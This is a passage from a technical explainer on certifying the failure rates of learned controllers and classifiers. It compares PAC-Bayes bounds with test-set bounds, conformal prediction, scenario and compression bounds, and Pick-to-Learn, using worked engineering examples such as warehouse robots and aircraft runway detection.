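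CVaR averages the worst losses regardless of which group they come from, but an engineer often knows in advance which group to worry about. Suppose a warehouse robot meets a wet floor in 1% of its runs. It fails in 0.1% of dry runs and 30% of wet ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.4%. A certificate for the overall rate can be correct and fairly tight even though the robot fails in nearly a third of wet runs. According to the paper on f-entropic risk measures, an i.i.d. sample tends to reproduce such imbalances, and a learning algorithm then neglects the small group.

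To address this, the paper bounds a reweighted risk. The user divides the data into groups, gives each a reference weight, and limits how far an adversary may raise any weight. If wet and dry runs have equal reference weights and the adversary may double either, it puts all the weight on wet runs, and the robot's risk becomes 30%. The paper proves bounds for both the average over Q and a single hypothesis drawn from Q, and trains models by minimising the second kind.

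Changing the weights doesn't add wet data, though. About 100 of the 10,000 runs are wet. With a KL divergence of 50, the Seeger–Maurer bound computed from those runs alone would be 43% even if the robot never failed in them. If the engineer had kept 100 wet runs out of training and the robot had passed them all, a test-set bound would be 3%.

### The KL divergence has no unit

The KL divergence in the bound is an allowance for searching. Similarly, an engineer who builds twenty prototypes and reports the best test result should also report that there were twenty. The KL divergence is the part of the bound that looks least like engineering, because it has no physical unit and no instrument measures it. Neither fact counts against the bound, just as the number of prototypes is worth reporting even though it has no unit.

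The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior doesn't depend on the units of the parameters, as long as the engineer converts both distributions. Changing a stiffness from newtons per metre to newtons per millimetre divides every value by 1,000 and multiplies both densities by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same. The same holds for any invertible change of parameters, such as taking logarithms.

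Units matter when they affect the choice of prior. For example, an engineer might have a Gaussian posterior for a stiffness, centred on 200 N/m with a standard deviation of 10 N/m, and accept the software's default prior, which is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The bounds below assume 10,000 data points and no training failures.

| Unit in the software | Prior standard deviation | KL divergence | Limit on the failure rate |
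| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N/m | 1 N/m | 20,047 | 87% |
| N/mm | 1,000 N/m | 4.1 | 0.12% |

The controllers, the data and the posterior are the same in both rows. Both limits are valid, and only one is useful.

Uniform priors have a similar problem. If a device's time constant is between 1 and 100 seconds, a prior uniform in the time constant gives 9% of its weight to values below 10 seconds. A prior uniform in the rate, the reciprocal of the time constant, gives those same values 91%.

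The KL divergence also depends on how the network's weights are scaled, so an engineer can't measure it by testing the device. Many neural networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If both weights were 1, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the distance part of the KL divergence rises from 1 to about 50. Two networks that behave identically can therefore receive different bounds. Both bounds are still valid upper limits, but the difference is awkward if we want the number to describe the network.

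### Can a prior contain physical knowledge?

The bounded number can correspond to a measurable quantity, and this is often easier to achieve in control than for an image classifier. An engineer may know the range of stiffness that the hardware allows, the gains that worked on the previous model, or which controllers make the plant unstable. The work on quadratic control describes the prior as an anchor against overfitting, and combines PAC-Bayes with *system level synthesis*, which describes a linear controller by how a disturbance at one moment affects the plant and the commands later on. An engineer can then express a physical expectation directly, such as that the effect of a push should die out within two seconds.

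*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* proves that physical knowledge tightens most of the bounds only if it leads the prior to give more weight to hypotheses with low training loss. A lucky guess that gave those hypotheses the same weight would produce the same number.

An example by Ebtekar and colleagues shows why the knowledge has to come from outside the data. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have observed that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "output equals input" fits these points and predicts 0 for an input of 0. A cubic formula, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits them just as well and predicts 9. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 functions, so a uniform prior over either family gives the same penalty, ln 361. The data give no reason to prefer one family, but an engineer who knows that the sensor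 is linear has such a reason. Ebtekar and colleagues add that success on earlier problems can't justify the preference by itself, because assuming that the success will carry over to a new problem is another extrapolation.

If the sensor is not linear, the chosen hypotheses will fit badly and the certificate will rise, but it will still be valid, as with any bad prior.

### When the operating conditions change

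The certificate for the warehouse robot covers runs from the same source as the training runs, in which 1% were wet. In a rainy season with 20% wet runs, the same robot and software fail in 6.1% of runs instead of 0.4%. δ doesn't cover this, because the sample was representative of the dry season. Haußmann and colleagues classify such a shift as a systematic uncertainty. Collecting more data from the old conditions doesn't reduce it, and most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for i.i.d. data, so their estimates may not rise when conditions change.

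A bound can still apply after conditions change if the engineer limits the change. If no condition becomes more than k times as common, the risk grows at most k-fold. Wet runs became 20 times as common, so a true risk of 0.4% could become at most 8%. A certificate based on 10,000 runs and a KL divergence of 50 limits the risk to 1.5% before the change and 30% after it. If the engineer knows the new proportions exactly and reweights the training losses to match, the limit falls only to about 27%, because the 100 wet runs then dominate the result.

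CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, is also the highest risk that a change in the mix of conditions can cause if no condition becomes more than 1/α times as common. The tail bounds above therefore also bound the risk after any such change.

Corrections based on k, the largest factor by which any condition becomes more common, don't help with new conditions. If no training run had ice on the floor but some future runs will, k is infinite. An engineer can instead assume a limit on how often ice will occur. If at most 3% of future runs are icy and the rest are like the training runs, the risk is at most 3 percentage points above the certificate, even if the robot fails on every icy run.

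Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest restricting the system instead. They borrow the idea of an *applicability domain* from chemical risk assessment, where a model may interpolate between known cases but not extrapolate beyond them. Outside this domain, a classifier should decline to answer. They also imagine separate distributions for different contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city, with a layer that recognises which one applies. Hardware engineers similarly give a component different failure rates at different temperatures. However, the layer that recognises the context can also fail, so the certificate has to include its mistakes.

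Engineers can also cause a distribution shift themselves. Kaindl and Kramer propose a loop in which a team trains a model, computes its error bound, and adds data if the bound is too high, especially edge cases and near misses. They acknowledge that this may break the assumption that the training and operating distributions match. If a team fills half its dataset with near misses, the bound applies to a distribution in which half of all cases are near misses. If the team repeats the loop ten times and reports the first satisfactory bound, it must also divide δ among the rounds.

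### Failures too rare to certify

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate any purely statistical certificate can guarantee. Suppose the prior is perfect, the posterior equals it, and a million independent trials produce no failures. With δ = 0.05, the Seeger–Maurer bound is ln(2√n/δ)/n, or 10.6 in a million, which is about one failure in 94,000 trials. A test-set bound for one fixed design would give about one in 334,000.

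*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) lists illustrative targets for an autonomous aircraft. The permitted probability per approach is 1 in 10,000 for failing to detect the runway (a "major" failure), 1 in 10 million for an error in latitude ("hazardous"), and 1 in a billion for an erroneous pitch angle ("catastrophic"). The table shows how many independent approaches without a failure each target would require at 95% confidence.

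| Target per approach | Test-set bound | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 0 | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 94,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 130 million | 640 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 15 billion | 66 billion |

Durand and colleagues worked at Xwing, whose cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week. At that rate, 30,000 approaches take about a year and a half, and 3 billion take over 140,000 years. So an airline could check the mildest target from flight data but not the strictest, with or without PAC-Bayes. A simulator that needs 0.01 seconds per approach could run 3 billion in about a year on one processor, but the certificate would then apply only to the simulator.

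The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of files in a dataset. The certification set of Durand and colleagues has 3,488 images from nine flights. If the images were independent and the detector made no errors on them, its error rate would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But images from one flight share the weather, the camera and often the runway. If only the flights are independent, nine flights without a failure would put the failure rate per flight below 28% with the same confidence.

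### Using the number in a hazard analysis

Certification researchers don't expect a learned component to meet the strictest targets alone. In a *functional hazard analysis*, engineers list what each part of a system does, how it can fail and how bad the result would be, then assign each failure a permitted probability. Kaindl and Kramer propose using the component's error bound in this analysis to check that the resulting probability of a hazard stays below a *tolerable hazard rate*. They consider this more ambitious than current practice for ordinary software, where the main standards require a rigorous process but not a failure probability. They distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer perform its function. A hardware fault can also cause a failure, so the error bound is only one input to the analysis.

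Durand and colleagues estimate how often the runway detector fails. Its output passes through consistency checks and comparisons with satellite navigation and the airport's landing signals, so the detector itself only needs to meet a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The training loss combines the position of a box around the runway with the similarity of its corner points, so they had to define failure separately. They then used an algorithm that picks informative simulated approaches, fits a simple model of where the detector fails, and averages over an assumed distribution of approaches. They stopped it early, for illustration, and it estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, 58 times the target. This estimate is not an upper limit with a stated confidence.

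One remedy is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. This excludes about 18% of the operating conditions under the assumed distribution, which narrows the claim about the detector without changing the detector itself. A PAC-Bayes user could do the same, but would have to compute a new bound from the remaining data, and either choose the cut-off in advance or adjust δ to account for the choice.

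Multiplying two components' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if they fail independently. If a detector misses the runway in 1 approach out of 10,000 and a camera-based monitor fails in 1 out of 1,000, independence would put the joint failure rate at 1 in 10 million. But if fog is present in 1 approach out of 1,000, the monitor always fails in fog, and all of the detector's misses happen in fog, then both fail together in 1 approach out of 10,000, and the monitor catches none of the detector's misses. An engineer can't tell these two cases apart from separate certificates, because each certificate is an average over all conditions. Using a loss that is 1 only when both components fail would bound the joint failure rate directly, but certifying 1 in 10 million that way takes the hundreds of millions of approaches in the table.

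In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, place PAC-Bayes bounds under "provability", next to formal methods. They describe the theory as bounding the error of a majority vote, although the standard bound is on the average error of the individual voters. They summarise the European rules as requiring safe operation "under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions". A bound on average error doesn't show that a system meets this requirement, because fog, for example, counts towards the average only in proportion to how often it occurs, and the rule covers it however rare it is. Vidot and colleagues also say it is difficult to describe the operating conditions thoroughly and then show that the collected data represent them. The bound assumes that the data are representative.

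The confidence parameter δ also has to suit the target, since a 5% chance of a false certificate is large next to a target of 1 in 10,000. Making δ much smaller loosens the bound relatively little, because the bound depends on δ only through its logarithm. Campi and Garatti recommend values such as 10^−5 or 10^−6 for their own bounds. In the example with a million failure-free trials, reducing δ from 0.05 to 10^−6 roughly doubles the limit, from 1.1 to 2.1 in 100,000.

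δ limits how often the procedure issues false certificates, so even a small δ doesn't give the probability that a particular certificate is false. If every controller a firm makes has a failure rate of 10%, every certificate with a bound below 10% is false. Such certificates are rare, but a buyer who picks the lowest bound may well get one. Garatti and Campi prove that, in their own theory, judging the case at hand from features of the data is impossible without further assumptions. The obvious assumption is a prior over the possible sources of data, but they call formulating one "a formidable task" in almost any real application. For their method, a much simpler prior on how many data points determine the solution is enough. A PAC-Bayes prior can't fill this role because it is a distribution over designs and contains no information about how often fog occurs.

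## What do other ways of certifying a learned design offer instead?

An engineer who wants a certificate for one fixed design can avoid averaging over hypotheses. The simplest way is to test the design on data not used to make it. Other methods train on all the data and derive the certificate from how few data points the design depends on.

### Testing on withheld data

Suppose an engineer trains a controller, fixes it, and runs it in m new independent trials, of which k fail. The *binomial test-set bound* is the value of ε that solves

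Σ (m choose j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(m−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true risk is ε. If the risk were any higher, the probability of a result this good would be below δ. With no failures, the solution is ε = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is about 3/m for δ = 0.05. So 1,000 trials without a failure certify a risk of at most 0.30%. Five failures would raise the limit to 1.0%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 3.9% even with no failures. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, note that if the data are assumed only to be independent and identically distributed, no test-set bound for losses of 0 or 1 can be tighter than the binomial one.

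A larger test set tightens the bound but leaves less data for training, so the design gets worse.

A test set can also be reused only in limited ways. If the engineer chooses ten candidate designs in advance, all ten can be tested on the same 1,000 trials. Using δ/10 for each keeps all ten certificates valid, and a design with no failures gets an upper bound of 0.53% on its failure rate. But if the engineer looks at which trials failed and repairs the controller, the repaired version needs new trials.

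### Conformal prediction

A test set measures how often a design misses a tolerance that the engineer fixed beforehand. In *conformal prediction*, the engineer instead fixes an acceptable failure rate and computes the tolerance from the data. In the *split* version, the engineer trains on one part of the data and computes a score for each point in the other part, the calibration set.

For the robot arm that places parts, the score could be the position error. The engineer decides beforehand to use the tenth-largest error from 1,000 calibration moves as the tolerance, then runs the moves and finds that this error is, say, 7 mm. Nine calibration moves exceed it, so the test-set formula with k = 9 gives 95% confidence that at most 1.6% of new moves will miss by more than 7 mm.

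The calibration data do not show that 7 mm is good enough. A badly tuned arm would get an equally valid certificate with a larger tolerance.

Conformal prediction is often described with a different guarantee, that a new error exceeds the tenth-largest error in the calibration set with a probability of at most 10/1,001, or 1.0%. That probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as new moves. The 1.6% figure is higher because it has to hold for 95% of the calibration sets the engineer might have collected.

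### Designs that depend on few data points

Control engineers have developed the *scenario approach* since the mid-2000s to avoid withholding data. A scenario is one observation of the uncertain conditions, such as the wind during a flight. The engineer optimises the design so that it meets a requirement in all N observed scenarios. Usually only a few of them, the *support scenarios*, determine the design, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged.

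A design with few support scenarios is likely to generalise. Suppose we collect N + 1 scenarios and choose one at random to be the "new" one. If the design made from the other N fails in the new scenario, then including that scenario would have changed the design, so it is a support scenario of the full set. If the full set has at most k support scenarios, the probability of such a failure is at most k/(N + 1). For example, the smallest interval that contains 1,000 measurements depends only on the lowest and highest, so the next measurement falls outside it with probability at most 2/1,001.

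This argument gives only an average over samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability for the actual sample, researchers use *compression* theory, which covers any design that a fixed procedure can rebuild from a subset of the data. Older compression bounds include a penalty for the number of subsets the procedure could have selected, as in the hypernetwork example earlier. Campi and Garatti obtain much tighter bounds for selection rules with the *preference* property. If such a rule selects a subset T from a dataset, it still selects T after any of the other data are removed. The interval has this property because deleting measurements inside it does not change its ends.

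Suppose the rule retains k of the N points and the design meets the requirement on all the others. The equation that Campi and Garatti solve for the limit ε can be rewritten as

N ε × Pr(exactly k failures) = δ × Pr(more than k failures),

where both probabilities are for N independent trials with a failure rate of ε. With 5 points retained out of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4%, compared with 3.2% for the older kind of bound. The next table compares it with an ordinary test on 1,000 fresh trials.

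| k | Compression bound, k of 1,000 points retained | Test-set bound, k failures in 1,000 fresh trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 13.2% | 11.7% |

A retained point therefore raises the bound slightly more than a test failure does, but the engineer can use the same 1,000 points for training and certification.

*A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) compared scenario bounds with older ones for support vector machines, classifiers that depend only on the data points nearest their boundary. On 13 real datasets, the scenario bounds were never vacuous, and they were often the tightest when the classifier could fit all its training data.

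### Certifying a property that the design ignored

Engineers often care about requirements they did not or could not include in the optimisation. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, show how to certify these requirements from the same data used for the design. They pair the design with a count of the scenarios that fail the extra requirement. A new failing scenario would change this count, so the theory can treat it like a scenario that changes the design. The total k is then the number of support scenarios plus the number of other scenarios that fail the requirement.

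Carè and colleagues' main example is the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain coefficients. From 2,000 randomly drawn aircraft models, they computed a controller and a guaranteed cost of 12.04. The cost combines deviations from steady flight with control effort. Only four scenarios determined the controller, so at most 1.53% of aircraft models violate the conditions behind this guarantee. They then tested a stricter condition, which guarantees a cost of at most 9.63. It failed in 71 scenarios, which makes k = 75 and limits the share of models that violate it to 6.94%.

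Both limits use δ = 10^−7. At that confidence, 71 failures in a separate test on 2,000 new models would give a limit of about 6.2%, so reusing the design data raises the limit by less than one percentage point. The models came from uniform distributions over assumed ranges, so the certificates cover real aircraft only if those aircraft resemble that population.

The method also helps when the real requirement is hard to optimise. Carè and colleagues want a controlled inverted pendulum to settle quickly without much oscillation, but this depends on the controller's coefficients in a complicated way. They optimise a simpler criterion, then count the scenarios that fail the real requirement.

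### Pick-to-Learn, step by step

Most learning algorithms use every data point they receive, so they have no small set of support scenarios. In 2023, Paccagnan and colleagues introduced *Pick-to-Learn* (P2L), which wraps around any learning algorithm and makes its result depend on a selected subset. The engineer supplies the algorithm, an initial design, a requirement, and a measure of how badly a data point fails it. The procedure is:

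1. Start with an empty training set T and the initial design.
2. Check the current design on every data point outside T. If none fails, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the worst-failing point into T.
4. Run the learning algorithm on T alone to get a new design, and return to step 2.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the final design's risk is at most the compression bound with k equal to the number of points in T. If the engineer used some of the data to make the initial design, N counts only the remaining data.

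P2L has the preference property whatever algorithm is inside it. Each step depends only on which point fails worst, so deleting points that are never picked would not change any step, and P2L would return the same T and the same design.

Suppose P2L has 1,000 recorded flights and stops with 20 of them in T. The final controller succeeds on the other 980, and the limit on its risk is 3.6%. An independent test with 980 successes would give a limit of 0.31%. P2L's limit is higher because it checked the 980 flights in every round and would have trained on any that kept failing, so they are not an independent test.

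Paccagnan and colleagues extended the method in 2025 so that it can stop while some of the remaining points still fail. The bound then uses the number of points in T plus the number of remaining failures. The engineer can also compare the designs from all N possible stopping times and keep the one with the lowest limit, if each limit uses δ/N instead of δ. This change loosens the bound only slightly.

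### Pick-to-Learn in control experiments

The 2025 paper tests P2L on simulated control problems. Three of them give a direct numerical comparison.

| Task | Data | P2L | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclose the final states of an oscillator (smaller area is better) | 2,000 final states | 0.362 | 0.410 conformal, 0.406 test set |
| Control a system with one state variable (limit on the failure rate) | 128 runs | 29.4% | 35.3% PAC-Bayes |
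| Fly a drone past obstacles to a target (certified success rate) | 50 runs | over 64% | 38% model-based |

In the oscillator task, the starting state is uncertain and the engineer wants a small region that will contain the final state. Paccagnan and colleagues set all the methods to the same certificate, which on average allowed 3.4% of final states to fall outside the region. For each alternative to P2L, they tried nine ways of splitting the data and kept the best result, without correcting for the extra attempts. P2L's region was still about 11% smaller than the better alternative's. They left out PAC-Bayes because earlier work had found it looser than conformal prediction on this problem.

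The second task compares P2L directly with PAC-Bayes. The controller has two gains with 100 possible values each, and a run fails if its cost exceeds 4. PAC-Bayes used Catoni's bound with a uniform prior over the 10,000 controllers, in a disintegrated form that covers one drawn controller. P2L gave a tighter limit and also had a lower actual failure rate, 16.4% against 17.9%. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest that PAC-Bayes did worse because it selects controllers by minimising a loose bound, whereas P2L selects from the data alone and computes the bound afterwards. The uniform prior also disadvantaged PAC-Bayes, because an engineer who knew roughly which gains were sensible could have chosen a prior that lowered the KL divergence.

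The drone had to reach its target in gusty wind. The alternative method builds a set of models that contains the true dynamics with high confidence, then designs a controller for the worst model in the set. P2L used the same technique to propose controllers, but its certificate did not require the set to contain the true dynamics, so the set could be much smaller.

Neither comparison includes a held-out test, which might have given a better guarantee in both. In the one-variable task, suppose 28 runs were enough to tune the two gains to a failure rate of about 16%. Then 16 failures in the other 100 runs would give an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate at the same 99% confidence, below P2L's 29.4%. For the drone, a controller trained on 25 runs that failed in two of the other 25 would have a certified success rate of about 70%. It is unclear whether 25 runs are enough to train such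 a controller, but the published results do not show that P2L beats a sensible split between training and test runs on these tasks.

P2L has a clearer advantage in a *robust control* problem, where one controller has to work for a whole family of plants. The standard method proves stability with a single mathematical function shared by all 10,000 sampled plants, and no such function could be found beyond a certain level of uncertainty. P2L optimises for only the few plants in T, so it can use a separate function for each. It produced good controllers at levels of uncertainty where the standard method failed.

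Paccagnan and colleagues also certified a neural-network controller that steers two robots through a narrow gap. An earlier PAC-Bayes study of the same task gave no risk bound. They think this was probably because of the computation required.

### Tests on image classifiers

Bazinet and colleagues trained networks with P2L to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. For 0 and 8, P2L retained about 92 of 10,597 images, and the resulting network had a test error of 0.25%, close to the 0.22% of a network trained on all the images. The certificate was 1.04% at 99% confidence, while a compression bound that ignores the preference property gave 5.0%. A held-out test would probably have given a lower certificate than P2L. If a network trained on half the images made 13 errors on the other 5,300, its certificate would be about 0.5%.

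They also compared P2L with PAC-Bayes on all ten digits, using the log-loss instead of the error rate. P2L's own bound covers only losses of 0 or 1, so they derived a more general compression bound. PAC-Bayes gave a limit of 0.0112 and P2L gave 0.8279.

The real gap is probably smaller, because the PAC-Bayes losses may have been divided by 11.5 to fit between 0 and 1 while the others were not. That would explain why the table of results gives the PAC-Bayes network a test loss of 0.0045, about a tenth of an ordinary network's loss. If so, the PAC-Bayes limit would be about 0.13 on a common scale, still far below 0.83.

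Bazinet and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. PAC-Bayes training minimises the training loss and the KL divergence together, whereas P2L picks the worst-failing points and has almost no control over how many it will need. But PAC-Bayes needs more computation.

### How much better can the bounds get?

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the bound of Campi and Garatti cannot be tightened if preference is the only assumption. They construct a case in which it fails with a probability as close to δ as we like. The data are N random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from lowest to highest. The rule retains the lowest number if it is below a first threshold, the next if it is below a second threshold, and so on, and it stops at the first number that is not below its threshold. After retaining k numbers, the rule would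 change its selection for any new number below the next threshold. Each threshold is just above the corresponding limit ε, so the bound fails whenever the rule stops early. The probability of stopping early approaches δ as the thresholds approach the limits.

No valid bound can therefore be lower for every k at once, though another bound can be lower for some values of k and higher for others. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, use this freedom to improve the rate at which the bound tightens. Let k again be the number of retained points plus the number of other failures. In the earlier bound, the margin above k/N shrinks as √(ln N / N). Their new bound is

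R(h) ≤ k/N + max{ 1/√N, 2 ln(1/δ)/√N },

so its margin shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as in an ordinary test of a fixed design.

The result matters more for theory than for certificates. Garatti and Campi acknowledge that the new bound is usually worse for moderate N. With k = 5, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, its sharpest version gives 9.7%, while the earlier bound gives 1.4%. Even with a million points and k = 100,000, the new bound gives 10.27% and the earlier one 10.12%.

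They also show why k has to include the retained points as well as the failures. Suppose the data are points on a circle, and the design is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The shape has no training failures, but every new point on the circle falls outside it, so its risk is 1. Every data point is a corner of the shape and has to be retained, so k/N is also 1.

### What these methods still require

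All of these certificates assume independent data from the operating distribution, as the basic PAC-Bayes bounds do.

P2L also has to retrain the design each time it picks a point. The early rounds are fast because T is small, and each round can start from the previous design. The engineer can also add several points per round, with a similar guarantee. If the first attempt gives a poor result and the engineer tries another learning algorithm, they have to split δ between the certificates.

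The certificate is weak when the design depends on many data points. Bazinet and colleagues used a version of P2L to train decision forests that predict concrete strength. The root-mean-square error on test data was 8.5, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary forest, and the certificate was 31.7. The engineer has to run P2L to find out how many points it needs.

A good initial design helps because it leaves P2L fewer failures to correct. For the ten-digit task, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data, then refined it with P2L. The initial design has much the same role as a data-dependent prior in PAC-Bayes.

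| Method | Object certified | Data withheld | Choices required | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-set bound | One fixed design | The test set | The split | One training run and one test |
| Split conformal prediction | A tolerance for one fixed design | The calibration set | The split, the score and the target failure rate | One training run and one calibration pass |
| Scenario approach | One optimised design | None | A requirement and a suitable optimisation problem | One optimisation, plus a search for the support scenarios |
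| Pick-to-Learn | One design from any learning algorithm | None, apart from data for the initial design | The algorithm, the initial design and a measure of failure | Up to one training run per retained point |
| PAC-Bayes, standard | The average over a posterior | None, apart from data for the prior | The prior, the family of posteriors and the loss | Training a distribution and testing many draws from it |
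| PAC-Bayes, disintegrated | One hypothesis drawn from the posterior | None, apart from data for the prior | As for the standard form, plus a training rule fixed in advance | Training a distribution and testing one draw |
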